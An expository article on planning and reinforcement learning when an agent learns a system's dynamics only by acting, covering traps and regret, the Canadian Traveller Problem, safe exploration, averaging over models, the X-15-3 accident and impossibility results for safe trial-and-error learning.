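# Planning with incomplete information: risks when an agent learns how a system works only while carrying out its plan

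## What it means to plan without knowing how the system works

Planning with incomplete information means choosing what to do in a system without fully knowing how it will respond. In many systems, an agent can find out what an action does only by taking it. A cook who burns a tray of biscuits in an unfamiliar oven can turn the heat down for the next one, but an engineer who opens the wrong valve in an unfamiliar chemical plant may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

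Several fields have worked on this problem. Decision theory is the study of how to choose sensibly under uncertainty. In automated planning, a branch of computer science, researchers build programs that search for sequences of actions. Control theory covers how to steer machines and processes. In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. The vocabularies of these fields differ but overlap a good deal, and one small example can introduce most of the ideas they share.

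### The two bridges

An agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program, stands at home beside a river with two bridges. One bridge is sound, and the other will collapse under the agent and drop it into an inescapable pit. The agent does not know which bridge is sound, but believes it is the left one with probability *p* and the right one with probability 1 − *p*.

Crossing the sound bridge is worth 10 to the agent, staying home is worth 6, and falling into the pit is worth 0 and is permanent. Before committing, the agent can run a test that lowers its payoff by 1 and shows for certain which bridge is sound.

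| What the agent does | If the left bridge is sound | If the right bridge is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses by the left bridge | 10 | 0 |
| Crosses by the right bridge | 0 | 10 |
| Stays home | 6 | 6 |
| Tests first | 1 less than the payoff of what it does next | 1 less than the payoff of what it does next |

What the agent should do depends on *p* and on whether the goal is a guaranteed result or only a good average one.

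### States, actions, dynamics and rewards

The usual model for this sort of problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four main parts. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next; in the example, the states are "at home", "across the river" and "in the pit". An action is something the agent can do in a state. The dynamics, or transition function, determine which state follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state. Where chance plays a part, they give the probability T(s′ | s, a) of landing in each possible state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step that scores how well things are going.

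Control engineers use different terms for the same set-up, as Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*. They call the environment a plant and the agent a controller, and they count costs instead of rewards.

The Markov assumption, named after a Russian mathematician, is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If more of the past matters, one can always satisfy the assumption by enlarging the state to include it. The same technique is useful when the dynamics are unknown.

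A policy is a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has observed so far. If the agent knows the dynamics and can see the state, its policy can depend on the current state alone. While the agent is still learning the dynamics, its policy must also depend on its history. For example, the agent may be at home both before and after the test, but it knows more the second time and may act differently. A policy of this kind, drawn as a tree with a branch for each possible observation, is a conditional plan. "Test, then cross by whichever bridge turns out to be sound" is a conditional plan with two branches.

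To compare policies one adds up the rewards that each can expect to bring:

V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over all chance outcomes, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps from now counts as 0.86. If rewards are bounded, a discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite even when the process has no fixed end. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops at the next step.

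If the agent knows every part of the decision problem, can see the current state, and has few enough states and actions to list in a table, it can calculate the best policy. The standard technique, dynamic programming, computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. While carrying out the policy, the agent still learns which random outcomes occur, but nothing new about the system's rules.

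### Three kinds of ignorance

An agent may be unable to say what will happen next for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Some outcomes are random but have known odds. Suppose both bridges are old and each gives way on one crossing in ten, and the agent knows this. It cannot learn whether the planks will hold this time, however long it studies them. An ordinary MDP covers this case because the one-in-ten chance is part of the dynamics.

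The current state may also be hidden. The agent might know everything about both bridges, including which one is sound, but be standing in thick fog and not know which one is in front of it. In Murphy's maze example, an agent that sees a door could be in many different places, and each place may require a different action. The standard model for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that give only partial information about the state.

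When the dynamics are unknown, as at the two bridges, the agent can see what state it is in but does not know the model parameters that determine what its actions will do. In a footnote, Murphy contrasts this with the ordinary POMDP, in which the agent knows the parameters but not the state.

Engineers and statisticians often draw a coarser distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the variability of events themselves, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) distinguishes them by whether gathering more data would reduce the uncertainty, since data can reduce only the epistemic kind. By that test, unknown dynamics are epistemic. So is any parameter with a fixed but unknown value, according to *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021),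 which adds that the classification depends on how one models the situation. Most people would attribute the result of a coin flip to chance, but an unfamiliar coin may also have a bias that one could learn about by flipping it.

The number *p* measures the agent's uncertainty about how the system works. Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.9 that the left bridge is sound. The bridge either holds on every crossing or fails on the first, so 0.9 does not mean that it fails on one crossing in ten. A test can move the agent's probability to 1 or 0 by showing whether the bridge is sound, whereas a known rate of collapse would stay the same whatever the test showed.

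### Possible models and beliefs

An agent that does not know the dynamics usually knows enough to list those it has not yet ruled out. These are its possible models, and one of them is assumed to be the true one. Safra and Tennenholtz's *On Planning while Learning* starts from such a list. The two-bridges example has two possible models, one in which the left bridge is sound and one in which the right bridge is.

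The agent relies on the nontrivial assumption that the true dynamics are on its list of models. If both bridges were rotten, an agent that considered only these two models could not find the true one, however carefully it weighed them.

A belief adds a probability to each possible model on the list, here *p* and 1 − *p*, which the agent revises as results come in. A test is an action that the agent takes mainly because its result will rule out some of the possible models. Many actions inform the agent without being tests. For example, stepping onto the left bridge also shows which model is correct, but learning this is unlikely to be the agent's main reason for doing it.

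An agent that has only a list of possible models can look for a plan that is guaranteed to work whichever model is true. If it also knows how probable each model is, it can look for the plan that does best on average. The textbook chapter *Sequential Decision Theory* distinguishes these two aims and justifies using the average by its effect on results when someone executes a plan many times. That justification is weaker for an agent that will carry out its plan only once, such as one that has a single river to cross.

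### Unknown dynamics as a hidden part of the state

We can turn unknown dynamics into a hidden state by adding to each ordinary state a label for which possible model is true. The agent can see where it is but not the label. For example, "at home" splits into "at home, left bridge sound" and "at home, right bridge sound", and the other states split likewise. Crossing by the left bridge leads to the far bank from the first state and to the pit from the second.

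In symbols, let m stand for a possible model and T_m for its dynamics. The enlarged problem has states (s, m) and the dynamics

T′((s′, m′) | (s, m), a) = T_m(s′ | s, a) if m′ = m, and 0 otherwise.

The last clause means that the label never changes. The agent now knows every rule of the enlarged problem but not which state it is in, so the problem is a POMDP. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this construction, adding the unknown parameters of the transition probabilities to the state. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) treats the whole transition function as the hidden variable, which the agent partially observes each time the state changes.

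Game theory has a similar method for players who do not know the rules of their game, such as which physical outcomes their choices produce. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) adds a lottery at the start of the game that assigns each player a type. All players know the odds, but each sees only his own type. This turns ignorance of the rules ("incomplete information") into ignorance of an earlier chance move ("imperfect information"), which game theorists could already analyze.

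Treating unknown dynamics as part of the hidden state turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), so any method for planning with hidden states can be applied. The problem is still hard to solve. Murphy calls the exact solution of a POMDP "wildly intractable", and practical methods approximate it. A POMDP also needs starting probabilities for whatever is hidden, so an agent that has a list of possible models but no probabilities for them can't fully specify one.

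A hidden label also differs somewhat from other hidden states because it stays fixed throughout the plan. When an agent moves through fog, its position changes, so what it saw an hour ago may no longer tell it where it is. But once it learns that the left bridge is sound, it can rely on that for the rest of the plan. The agent cannot change the label by acting, although it can learn what the label is.

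### Fixed and redrawn dynamics

Treating the label as permanent also assumes that the dynamics are fixed, meaning that they were settled before the agent began and do not change. With redrawn dynamics, a new draw at each step decides which model applies. If a lottery decided before every step which bridge would hold, the test would show which bridge was sound at the moment of testing, but the result would be out of date by the time the agent reached the bridge.

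If the odds of each draw are known and the draws are independent, redrawn dynamics are not really unknown at all. Let b(m) be the probability of drawing model m. The chance of moving from s to s′ under action a is then the weighted average

Σ_m b(m) T_m(s′ | s, a),

which is a single, known set of dynamics with an element of chance in it. The problem has become an ordinary MDP and there is nothing left to learn.

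For a single crossing without a test, the left bridge holds with probability *p* under either assumption. The choice of assumption matters once the agent can test the bridge or cross a second time. An agent that wrongly assumes the dynamics are redrawn each time will see no point in testing, while one that wrongly assumes they are fixed will rely on test results that no longer apply.

Some dynamics fall between the extremes and change only now and then. *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (2018) lets the hidden variable either stay fixed or change by a rule the agent knows. Murphy describes video games that randomly generate a new level for each round and keep it the same until the round ends. Learning helps in such games for as long as what the agent has learned still applies.

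### Traps and regret

The pit in the example is a trap, meaning a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and from which it cannot reach its goal or a good reward. The second condition is needed because many states that an agent never leaves are harmless. The far bank of the river may be one of them, since the journey ends there. An agent can move around within a trap, like someone who has passed through a one-way door into the wrong wing of a building. Whether an action leads into a trap depends on the dynamics, so an agent that does not know the dynamics may not know where the traps are. In the example, crossing by the left bridge is safe under one possible model and fatal under the other.

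Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, usually the best policy for the true dynamics. In the two-bridge example, an agent following that policy already knows which bridge is sound, crosses it and collects 10. An agent that falls into the pit has a regret of 10. An agent that stays home takes no risk but still has a regret of 4, so regret alone does not show that an agent chose badly.

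Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes the agent's regret grow at least in proportion to time. In Kosoy's example, an agent earns 1 per step as long as it keeps taking action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and earns 0 from then on, whatever it does. A thousand steps later, its regret is about 1,000. If a mistake instead loses the agent five steps' reward and then lets it resume, its regret stops at 5, which averages to almost nothing per step over a thousand steps.

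Researchers commonly say that an agent has learned its environment when its total regret grows more slowly than time, so that the loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent in a trap can never meet that standard, however much it learned by falling in. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with a formal regret guarantee assume every mistake is recoverable, which for the agent at the river would mean assuming there is no pit.

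## How finding out late does harm

An agent that learns how a system works only by acting is worse off for learning late, even if every mistake is recoverable, because it has to undo what it did in ignorance. If some mistakes are permanent, it can lose everything it hoped to gain. It can also misjudge the danger before it starts, either by averaging over models that behave very differently or by counting on a way back that it will not be able to find.

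### Wasted effort: the Canadian Traveller Problem

In 1991 the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the Canadian Traveller Problem. A traveller wants to get from a start to a target over the shortest possible distance and has a map that shows every road and its length. Snow has blocked up to *k* roads, but the map does not show which, and the traveller discovers that a road is blocked only on reaching one end of it. The usual version also assumes that the traveller can use every open road in both directions and that at least one route to the target is open. The set of blocked roads does not change during the journey, so the dynamics are fixed, and each set that fits these conditions is one possible model.

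Researchers judge a strategy by its competitive ratio. *The Canadian Traveller Problem on outerplanar graphs* (2024) defines this roughly as the distance the traveller covers divided by the distance they would have covered if they had known from the start which roads were blocked. The ratio is similar to regret, which uses a difference instead of a quotient.

In 2009 Stephan Westphal proved that no deterministic strategy can guarantee a ratio below 2k + 1. A deterministic strategy always makes the same choice after the same observations. The proof uses a map with k + 1 separate routes that meet only at the start and the target. Each route is a road of length 1 followed by a very short road of length ε that leads into the target. Suppose snow has blocked the short road on k of the routes. The traveller sees a block only after walking the whole long road, and then has to walk back to the start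 to try another route.

Because the strategy is deterministic, one can work out in advance the order in which the traveller will try the routes if each in turn proves to be blocked. The worst case leaves only the last of them open. The traveller then walks out and back k times before finding the open route:

distance walked = 2k + 1 + ε

shortest open route = 1 + ε

As ε shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches 2k + 1. Turning round halfway along a road only adds distance, because the traveller learns nothing there. With three blocked roads and four routes of about 10 km each, the traveller covers about 70 km to complete a 10 km journey.

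A simple strategy achieves this ratio on every map. *Canadian Traveller Problem with Predictions* (2022) describes Westphal's method, BACKTRACK, in which the traveller sets out along the shortest route on the map. When the traveller learns that a road on that route is blocked, they return to the start, cross the road off the map and try the shortest remaining route.

To see why this is enough, let d be the length of the shortest open route. The traveller never crosses off any part of that route, so they never try a route longer than d. A failed attempt therefore adds at most 2d to the distance travelled, there and back. Each failure reveals at least one more blocked road, so there are at most k failures, and the last trip is at most d long. The total distance is at most 2kd + d, or (2k + 1)d, even if the traveller doesn't know k.

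Taking the shortest detour from the current position, as most drivers would, can be much worse than going all the way back to the start. *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited* (2023) cites a proof that the ratio of this greedy strategy can grow exponentially in k. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) gives an example on an ordinary street grid, where the growth is slower but still in proportion to k. The target is three blocks to the east. After one block the traveller finds the roads ahead and to the south closed, so goes north. The next road east is closed too, and the traveller keeps going north because at every corner going on looks shorter than going back. With 12 closed roads the traveller covers 25 blocks, although a detour one street to the south would have taken 5. BACKTRACK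 avoids this drift because each new attempt begins at the start, from which the traveller can always reach the target within distance d.

Choosing at random also helps. If the traveller shuffles the k + 1 parallel routes before setting out, nobody can arrange for the open one to come last. On average the traveller tries half of the k blocked routes before the open one, so the expected ratio is 2 × k/2 + 1, or k + 1. Westphal showed that no randomised strategy can guarantee a lower expected ratio, even on maps where the routes never meet. In the example with three blocked roads, the expected journey falls from 70 km to 40 km, which is still four times the distance an informed traveller would cover.

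The ratio also depends on the layout of the roads. On a ring road there is only one wrong way to go, so the ratio is never more than 3. For grids with roads of equal length and no large holes, Chernyshev and colleagues found a strategy whose ratio grows only in proportion to √k, and proved that no deterministic strategy can achieve slower growth. The traveller has a distance limit that doubles each round, which prevents a long search in one direction while a short route is open in another.

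The worst case for grids shows why closed roads do less harm there than on parallel routes. The grid is ten blocks wide and ten blocks deep, with the start and target at opposite corners. Closed roads separate the rows everywhere except along the left and right edges, and every row but one is also closed at its far right end. The traveller has to try the rows one at a time and walks at least 200 blocks, ten times the length of the shortest open route. Of the 100 closed roads, 90 only separate the rows, and 10 create dead ends. On parallel routes, all 100 would create dead ends, and the traveller would walk 201 times the length of the shortest open route.

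Finding the best strategy for a particular map is itself hard. *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2024) notes that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that finding a strategy with a given guaranteed ratio is PSPACE-complete when the number of roads that may be blocked is not fixed. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast way to solve it. A complete strategy must cover every combination of discoveries the traveller might make, and 30 doubtful roads allow about a billion combinations.

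#### If the roads are one-way

The ratio of 2k + 1 holds only if the traveller can turn round. If the parallel routes are one-way streets leading towards the target, a traveller who picks a blocked route can neither go on nor go back, even though another route was open. Two routes and one blocked road are enough to defeat any deterministic strategy, because the block may be at the far end of whichever route the traveller takes, so no finite ratio is possible. A traveller who chooses at random among k + 1 routes, k of them blocked, arrives with probability 1/(k + 1), which is one chance in four when k is 3.

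There are also cases in between. Suppose the traveller can get back from a dead end, but only by a road that is *r* times as long as the way out. Each failure then costs 1 + r instead of 2, and the worst-case ratio on the parallel routes becomes

k(1 + r) + 1.

With three blocked roads, the ratio is 7 when r is 1, 34 when r is 10, and 304 when r is 100. The ratio grows without limit as r grows. A trap is the extreme case, in which there is no road back.

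Terrain can often be crossed in only one direction. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses a simulated landscape in its experiments, where every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can go down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it can see a square's height only from an adjacent square. The paper compares this kind of risk to skiing into a valley that has no lift.

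### Commitment

The agent at the two bridges faces the same difficulty in a single step. Suppose the bridges are equally likely to be sound, so that *p* is 0.5. Running the test and walking onto a bridge both teach the agent which bridge is sound. If it tests, it learns this while it can still choose, crosses by the sound bridge and ends up with 9. If it walks onto a bridge without testing, half the time it crosses and gets 10. The other half it falls into the pit and gets 0, having learned which bridge is sound too late to use it. The average is 5, which is less than the 6 it would get by staying home.

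Now replace the pit with a ditch. An agent that falls in can climb out, at a cost of *c*, and cross by the other bridge. Choosing a bridge at random is then worth

½ × 10 + ½ × (10 − c) = 10 − c/2.

If the penalty for climbing out is 3, this comes to 8.5, and the agent does much better by guessing than by staying home. It knows no more about the bridges than before (*p* is still 0.5). Guessing has become reasonable only because the agent can act on what it learns from a wrong guess. The ditch puts the agent in much the same position as a Canadian traveller choosing between two routes.

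This is also why a list of dangerous actions is not enough to protect an agent. At the river, a rule against every action that might be fatal would rule out both bridges, including the sound one. Learning does not solve the problem either, since no learner can avoid every trap when any first action may be fatal.

At the bridges, the agent learns almost immediately what it has committed itself to, but in other cases this can take much longer. An agent that climbs down into a basin may explore it for hours before it finds that every slope out is too steep. None of its later moves is a mistake, because it was already unable to get back out after the first step down. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated landscapes, an exploring agent that doesn't consider whether it can get back is stuck after its third move.

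The risks of small commitments also add up. In another of their examples, a step east is safe with probability 0.8, because an unseen square has five equally likely heights and one of them would block the way back. An agent might reasonably accept those odds once, but if it took ten such steps, each depending on a different unseen square, the chance that all ten were safe would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

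### Averaging over the models

An agent that has several possible models and a probability for each can simplify planning by averaging the models' dynamics, weighted by those probabilities. It then has only an ordinary MDP to solve, but the averaging can make a dangerous policy look safe.

Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely models and a policy that repeats the same action. They count a policy as safe if the agent has a high enough chance of being able to return to its starting point whenever someone recalls it. The policy in their example is safe under the average of the two models but unsafe under the agent's belief about them.

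For example, suppose an agent is considering whether to enter a yard through a door that will lock behind it. The only way home is then through a gate, which is equally likely to open at a push or be welded shut. The agent plans to keep pushing until the gate opens. In the averaged model, every push has an independent 50% chance of success.

| Pushes so far | Chance of still being in the yard, averaged model | Chance of still being in the yard, true belief |
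|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

A gate that does not open at the first push will never open, so patience makes no difference. Under the averaged model, however, a patient agent is almost certain to get out.

In symbols, let *q* be the chance that a push opens the gate, which is 1 under one model and 0 under the other, and let E stand for the average over the agent's belief. After n pushes, the chance that the agent is still in the yard is

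E[(1 − q)ⁿ] under the belief, and (1 − E[q])ⁿ under the averaged model.

The two figures are equal when n is 1 or the agent is certain about q. Otherwise, the figure from the averaged model is lower than the true one. This follows from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions.

An agent that averages in this way treats fixed dynamics as if they were redrawn each time it acts. At the gate, the agent could infer the result of every later push from the result of the first, but the averaged model leaves out this connection.

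The averaged model can also underestimate the chance of success. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.9 that a bridge is sound, and has to cross it ten times. Its chance of making all ten crossings is 0.9, because a bridge that holds once will always hold. The averaged model puts the chance at 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Averaging overestimates the chance of success when one success is enough and underestimates it when every attempt has to succeed. The overestimate is more dangerous because it occurs when an agent is trying to escape.

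Updating the belief along the way does not fix the plan. An agent that revised its probabilities after every push would see its mistake as soon as the gate failed to open, but it would already be in the yard by then.

Moldovan and Abbeel also tested the effect by simulating a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for which satellite height data were available. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees. They required at least a 98% chance that it could return, and in one version they calculated this chance from the averaged dynamics. That rover did as badly as one with no safety requirement, which soon got stuck in a crater. When they kept the 98% requirement but used a cautious estimate that allowed for the uncertainty in the belief, the rover covered more ground than the one with no requirement.

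The locked yard suggests why the average failed. In the simulation's landscape model, a slope is either climbable or not, and a rover that fails to climb it stays where it is. If the rover estimates a 30% chance that a slope is climbable, the averaged model gives each attempt a 30% chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying would nearly always get out. The test covered only one stretch of terrain, but the same failure should occur wherever an obstacle is permanent and a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was.

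### A way back that exists but is unknown

An agent that keeps its possible models separate can still go wrong if it checks only that there is a way back under each model, then concludes that it is safe to go ahead.

Moldovan and Abbeel give a counter-example, again with two equally likely models. The agent can go from its starting state to a state B. The way back from B leads through a state U under one model and through a state L under the other. The agent is certain that a way back exists but can't tell which one is right, so whichever it picks will fail half the time.

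The difference lies in when the agent has to choose its route. Let π be a policy for getting home, let R_m(π) be the chance that it succeeds if model m is true, and let b(m) be the probability of model m. If someone told the agent which model was true before it set off for home, its chance of returning would be

Σ_m b(m) max_π R_m(π) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

An agent without that help has to choose one policy for both models, and its chance is

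max_π Σ_m b(m) R_m(π) = ½.

The first figure can never be lower than the second, since an agent that knows the model could still follow the same policy. With ten possible ways home, of which only one is right, the figures would be 1 and 0.1. The more possible ways home there are, the less it helps the agent to know that one of them is right.

The example depends on two conditions. First, a wrong turn at B must be permanent. If the agent could return to B and try the other way, it would lose some time but still get home. In the Canadian Traveller Problem, the agent can turn back from a blocked road in this way, so it is enough to assume that some route is open. Second, the agent must have no way to learn which turn is right before taking one. If B had a signpost, "read the sign and follow it" would be a single policy that works under both models. A policy can depend on what the agent observes,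 so the agent does not need to know the way home when it leaves, as long as it can count on finding out in time.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore count a policy as safe only if a single return policy succeeds with a chosen probability across the agent's whole belief. It is not enough for each possible model to have its own way back.

### The loss of X-15-3

A fatal accident shows several of these harms in a physical system. The X-15, a rocket plane, flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968 for research into flight at very high speeds and altitudes. On 15 November 1967, one of the three aircraft, X-15-3, broke up in the air, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes it as the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

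An adaptive controller changes its own settings during flight. The X-15 needed different settings at different stages because the air was too thin at the top of its climb for its control surfaces to have much effect, and then thickened quickly on the way down. The most important setting was the gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move to correct a given error in the aircraft's rotation. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly. If it is too high, each correction overshoots and the aircraft begins to oscillate.

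Engineers would have needed accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics to calculate a schedule of gains in advance. The controller on X-15-3, the Honeywell MH-96, instead found suitable gains as it flew. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, it monitored its own output for oscillations at around half a cycle per second, raising the gain when there were none and lowering it when they appeared. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, by Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025), describes the system as operating "at the cusp of dynamic instability". Finding the limit this way works as long as the aircraft can recover from each brief oscillation, and for years it worked well. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with conventional controllers, and the fatal flight was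 its 65th.

The accident began with a different piece of equipment, an experimental probe in a pod on the aircraft's right wingtip. An ordinary commercial motor drove the probe. According to NASA (2015), the probe had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and the engineers assumed it would be acceptable everywhere. They did not know that the motor had a high-voltage component that would produce electric arcs in thin air. They learned how the motor behaved at high altitude only during a crewed flight.

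Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct what followed. X-15-3 dropped from its carrier aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc, which disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, and Adams reported that he had lost the dampers that steadied the aircraft in pitch and roll. The aircraft slowly drifted off its heading while ground control told him he was looking "real good". At 10:34:01 he reported he was in a spin.

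Half a minute later the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down and in a steep dive. After another seven seconds the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth as far and as fast as they could go. Oscillation normally led the controller to reduce its gain, but in the dive the oscillation was itself dangerous. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the limit cycle started.

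The original accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Later engineering analyses give more weight to the aircraft's systems but differ on how much to blame the controller.

Dydek and colleagues (2008) blame the MH-96 flight controller the most. They simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right wing's control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, went into a spin near the top of its flight and developed a limit cycle, much as X-15-3 had. When they repeated the simulation with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft completed its flight despite the same fault. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller.

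The simulation is better evidence about the two controllers than about what happened in 1967. Dydek and colleagues had no recorded data from the fatal flight, and they assumed the 80% loss as a possible effect of the electrical disturbance. Their simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one did.

NASA's later review, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), used reconstructed flight data and spread the blame more widely. It attributes the loss of control to a combination of electrical, flight control and instrument failures, which affected both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions. It traces the accident to management's failure to require tests of experimental equipment under flight conditions. It also blames the design of the aircraft's systems and ground control, neither of which alerted Adams that his controls and instruments might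 be unreliable.

They list the MH-96 as an important contributing factor. It was known to go into limit cycles (sustained oscillations) when its gain was at or near the maximum, and its design let a controller fault interfere with the pilot's own control. They conclude that the oscillations produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft. On this evidence, the controller removed the last chance of recovery, though it did not start the accident. They add that the oscillations would probably not have happened if Adams had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to do.

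The data reaching the ground became erratic almost three minutes before Adams reported the spin. Barshi and colleagues judge that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called off the mission when the signs of malfunction were clear.

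## Why trial and error alone cannot be made safe

A better plan would have avoided many of the losses described so far, but an agent that can learn only from the results of its own actions also faces losses that no plan can rule out. Two very simple environments are enough to prove this.

### Swapping the safe and the fatal action

Kosoy pairs the environment described earlier, in which action a is safe and action b is fatal, with one that differs only in that b is safe and a is fatal. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

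Before its first action, the agent has seen nothing that could tell the two apart, so it must behave the same way in both. Let q be the probability that it starts with b. Over T steps, its expected regret is at least

qT if b is fatal, and (1 − q)T if a is fatal.

The two figures add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Every algorithm therefore has regret that grows in proportion to time (linear regret) in at least one of the two environments. An agent that always starts with a loses nothing in one environment and everything in the other. An agent that tosses a coin loses an average of 500 out of 1,000 in both.

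More memory or computing power would not help, because the agent lacks information that it can get only by taking an action that may be fatal. The agent at the two bridges was better off because it could get information from a test instead.

A learner that only makes predictions can recover from its mistakes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a predictor whose average loss approaches that of someone who knows the true odds, whatever computer program generates the data, and adds that no similar bound can hold for an agent that acts. A forecaster who wrongly predicts sunshine can still forecast the next day's weather, but a wrong action can leave an agent with no further choices to make.

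A planner can also create the same difficulty by discarding information. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) considers a planner that uses only the average of the outcomes it predicts. In one environment a short crossing always works, and in another it leaves the agent permanently stuck with probability p. The average prediction is the same in both, so the planner must choose the same route.

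Suppose the crossing takes 20 time units, a safe detour takes 30, the episode lasts 100 and p is 0.25. A planner that takes the detour wastes 10 units if the crossing is safe. If the crossing is dangerous, a planner that takes it needs an average of 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 40 units, counting a stuck agent as using the whole episode. That is 10 more than the detour. Under some further conditions, a planner that does not rely on the average alone loses nothing in either environment. Kosoy's agent cannot do this because it never had the information.

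### Heaven or Hell

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an equivalent puzzle, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. They point out that any untried action poses the same dilemma. It might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it.

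Having a safe alternative does not remove the dilemma. Suppose a familiar action pays 0.6 per step, and an untried action commits the agent forever, either to a reward of 1 per step or to a reward of 0. If the agent first tries the new action after t of its T steps, its regret is

0.4t if the action leads to heaven, and 0.6(T − t) if it leads to hell.

Over 1,000 steps, the agent's regret could be 600 if it tries the action at once and 400 if it never tries it. The best compromise is to wait 600 steps, which makes the regret 240 whether the action turns out to be good or bad. Choosing the moment at random is no better, because the expected regret depends only on the average wait. Having more steps does not help either, since the compromise always gives a regret of 24% of the total number of steps. If the agent could abandon the new action after one step, it would risk a regret of only 0.6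 by trying it.

### A weaker standard

Low regret may be too much to ask of an agent that starts out ignorant. One could ask instead that it eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define this standard precisely. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in a given class,

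V\*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Here h_t is the agent's history up to time t, V^π(h_t) is the discounted reward it can expect from then on, and V\*(h_t) is the highest expected discounted reward any policy could achieve after the same history. Both values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In random environments, the gap between them must shrink to zero with probability 1.

A weaker version requires only that the gap's average over time shrink to zero. Suppose one slot machine pays out on two plays in three and another on one play in three. A strongly optimal agent must become ever less likely to choose the worse machine on any given play, while a weakly optimal agent can keep going back to it as long as the share of plays it spends there shrinks to zero.

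Both versions compare the agent with the best it could do given its past. Once it is in a trap, every policy is equally bad, so the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is unavoidable for learners when some mistakes are permanent.

An agent can therefore meet the standard without avoiding any traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that meeting it is itself dangerous. The proof concerns agents that meet the standard in all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Some of these environments change over time, and some never return to the same state.

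### Why the agent must try everything

The proof needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. Under this assumption, the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of getting the highest possible reward at nearly every step from then on. The agent may still get the highest reward infinitely often, as long as it does not get it for nearly all of the future it cares about. The proof needs this assumption because an agent that was already getting the highest possible reward all the time would have no reason to try anything else.

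Suppose the agent keeps returning to a room with a red button. It presses the button three times, nothing good happens, and it never presses it again. A second environment could behave just like the true one until the fourth press, then give the highest reward forever. A computer program could simulate this second environment, so it belongs to the class, and the agent has to become optimal there too.

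Because the agent never presses the button a fourth time, its experience is the same in both environments. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1 by some fixed margin. In the second environment, the best possible value is 1 whenever the agent is in the room, since a single press would earn the highest reward from then on. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore press the button a fourth time, and the same reasoning applies to every later press.

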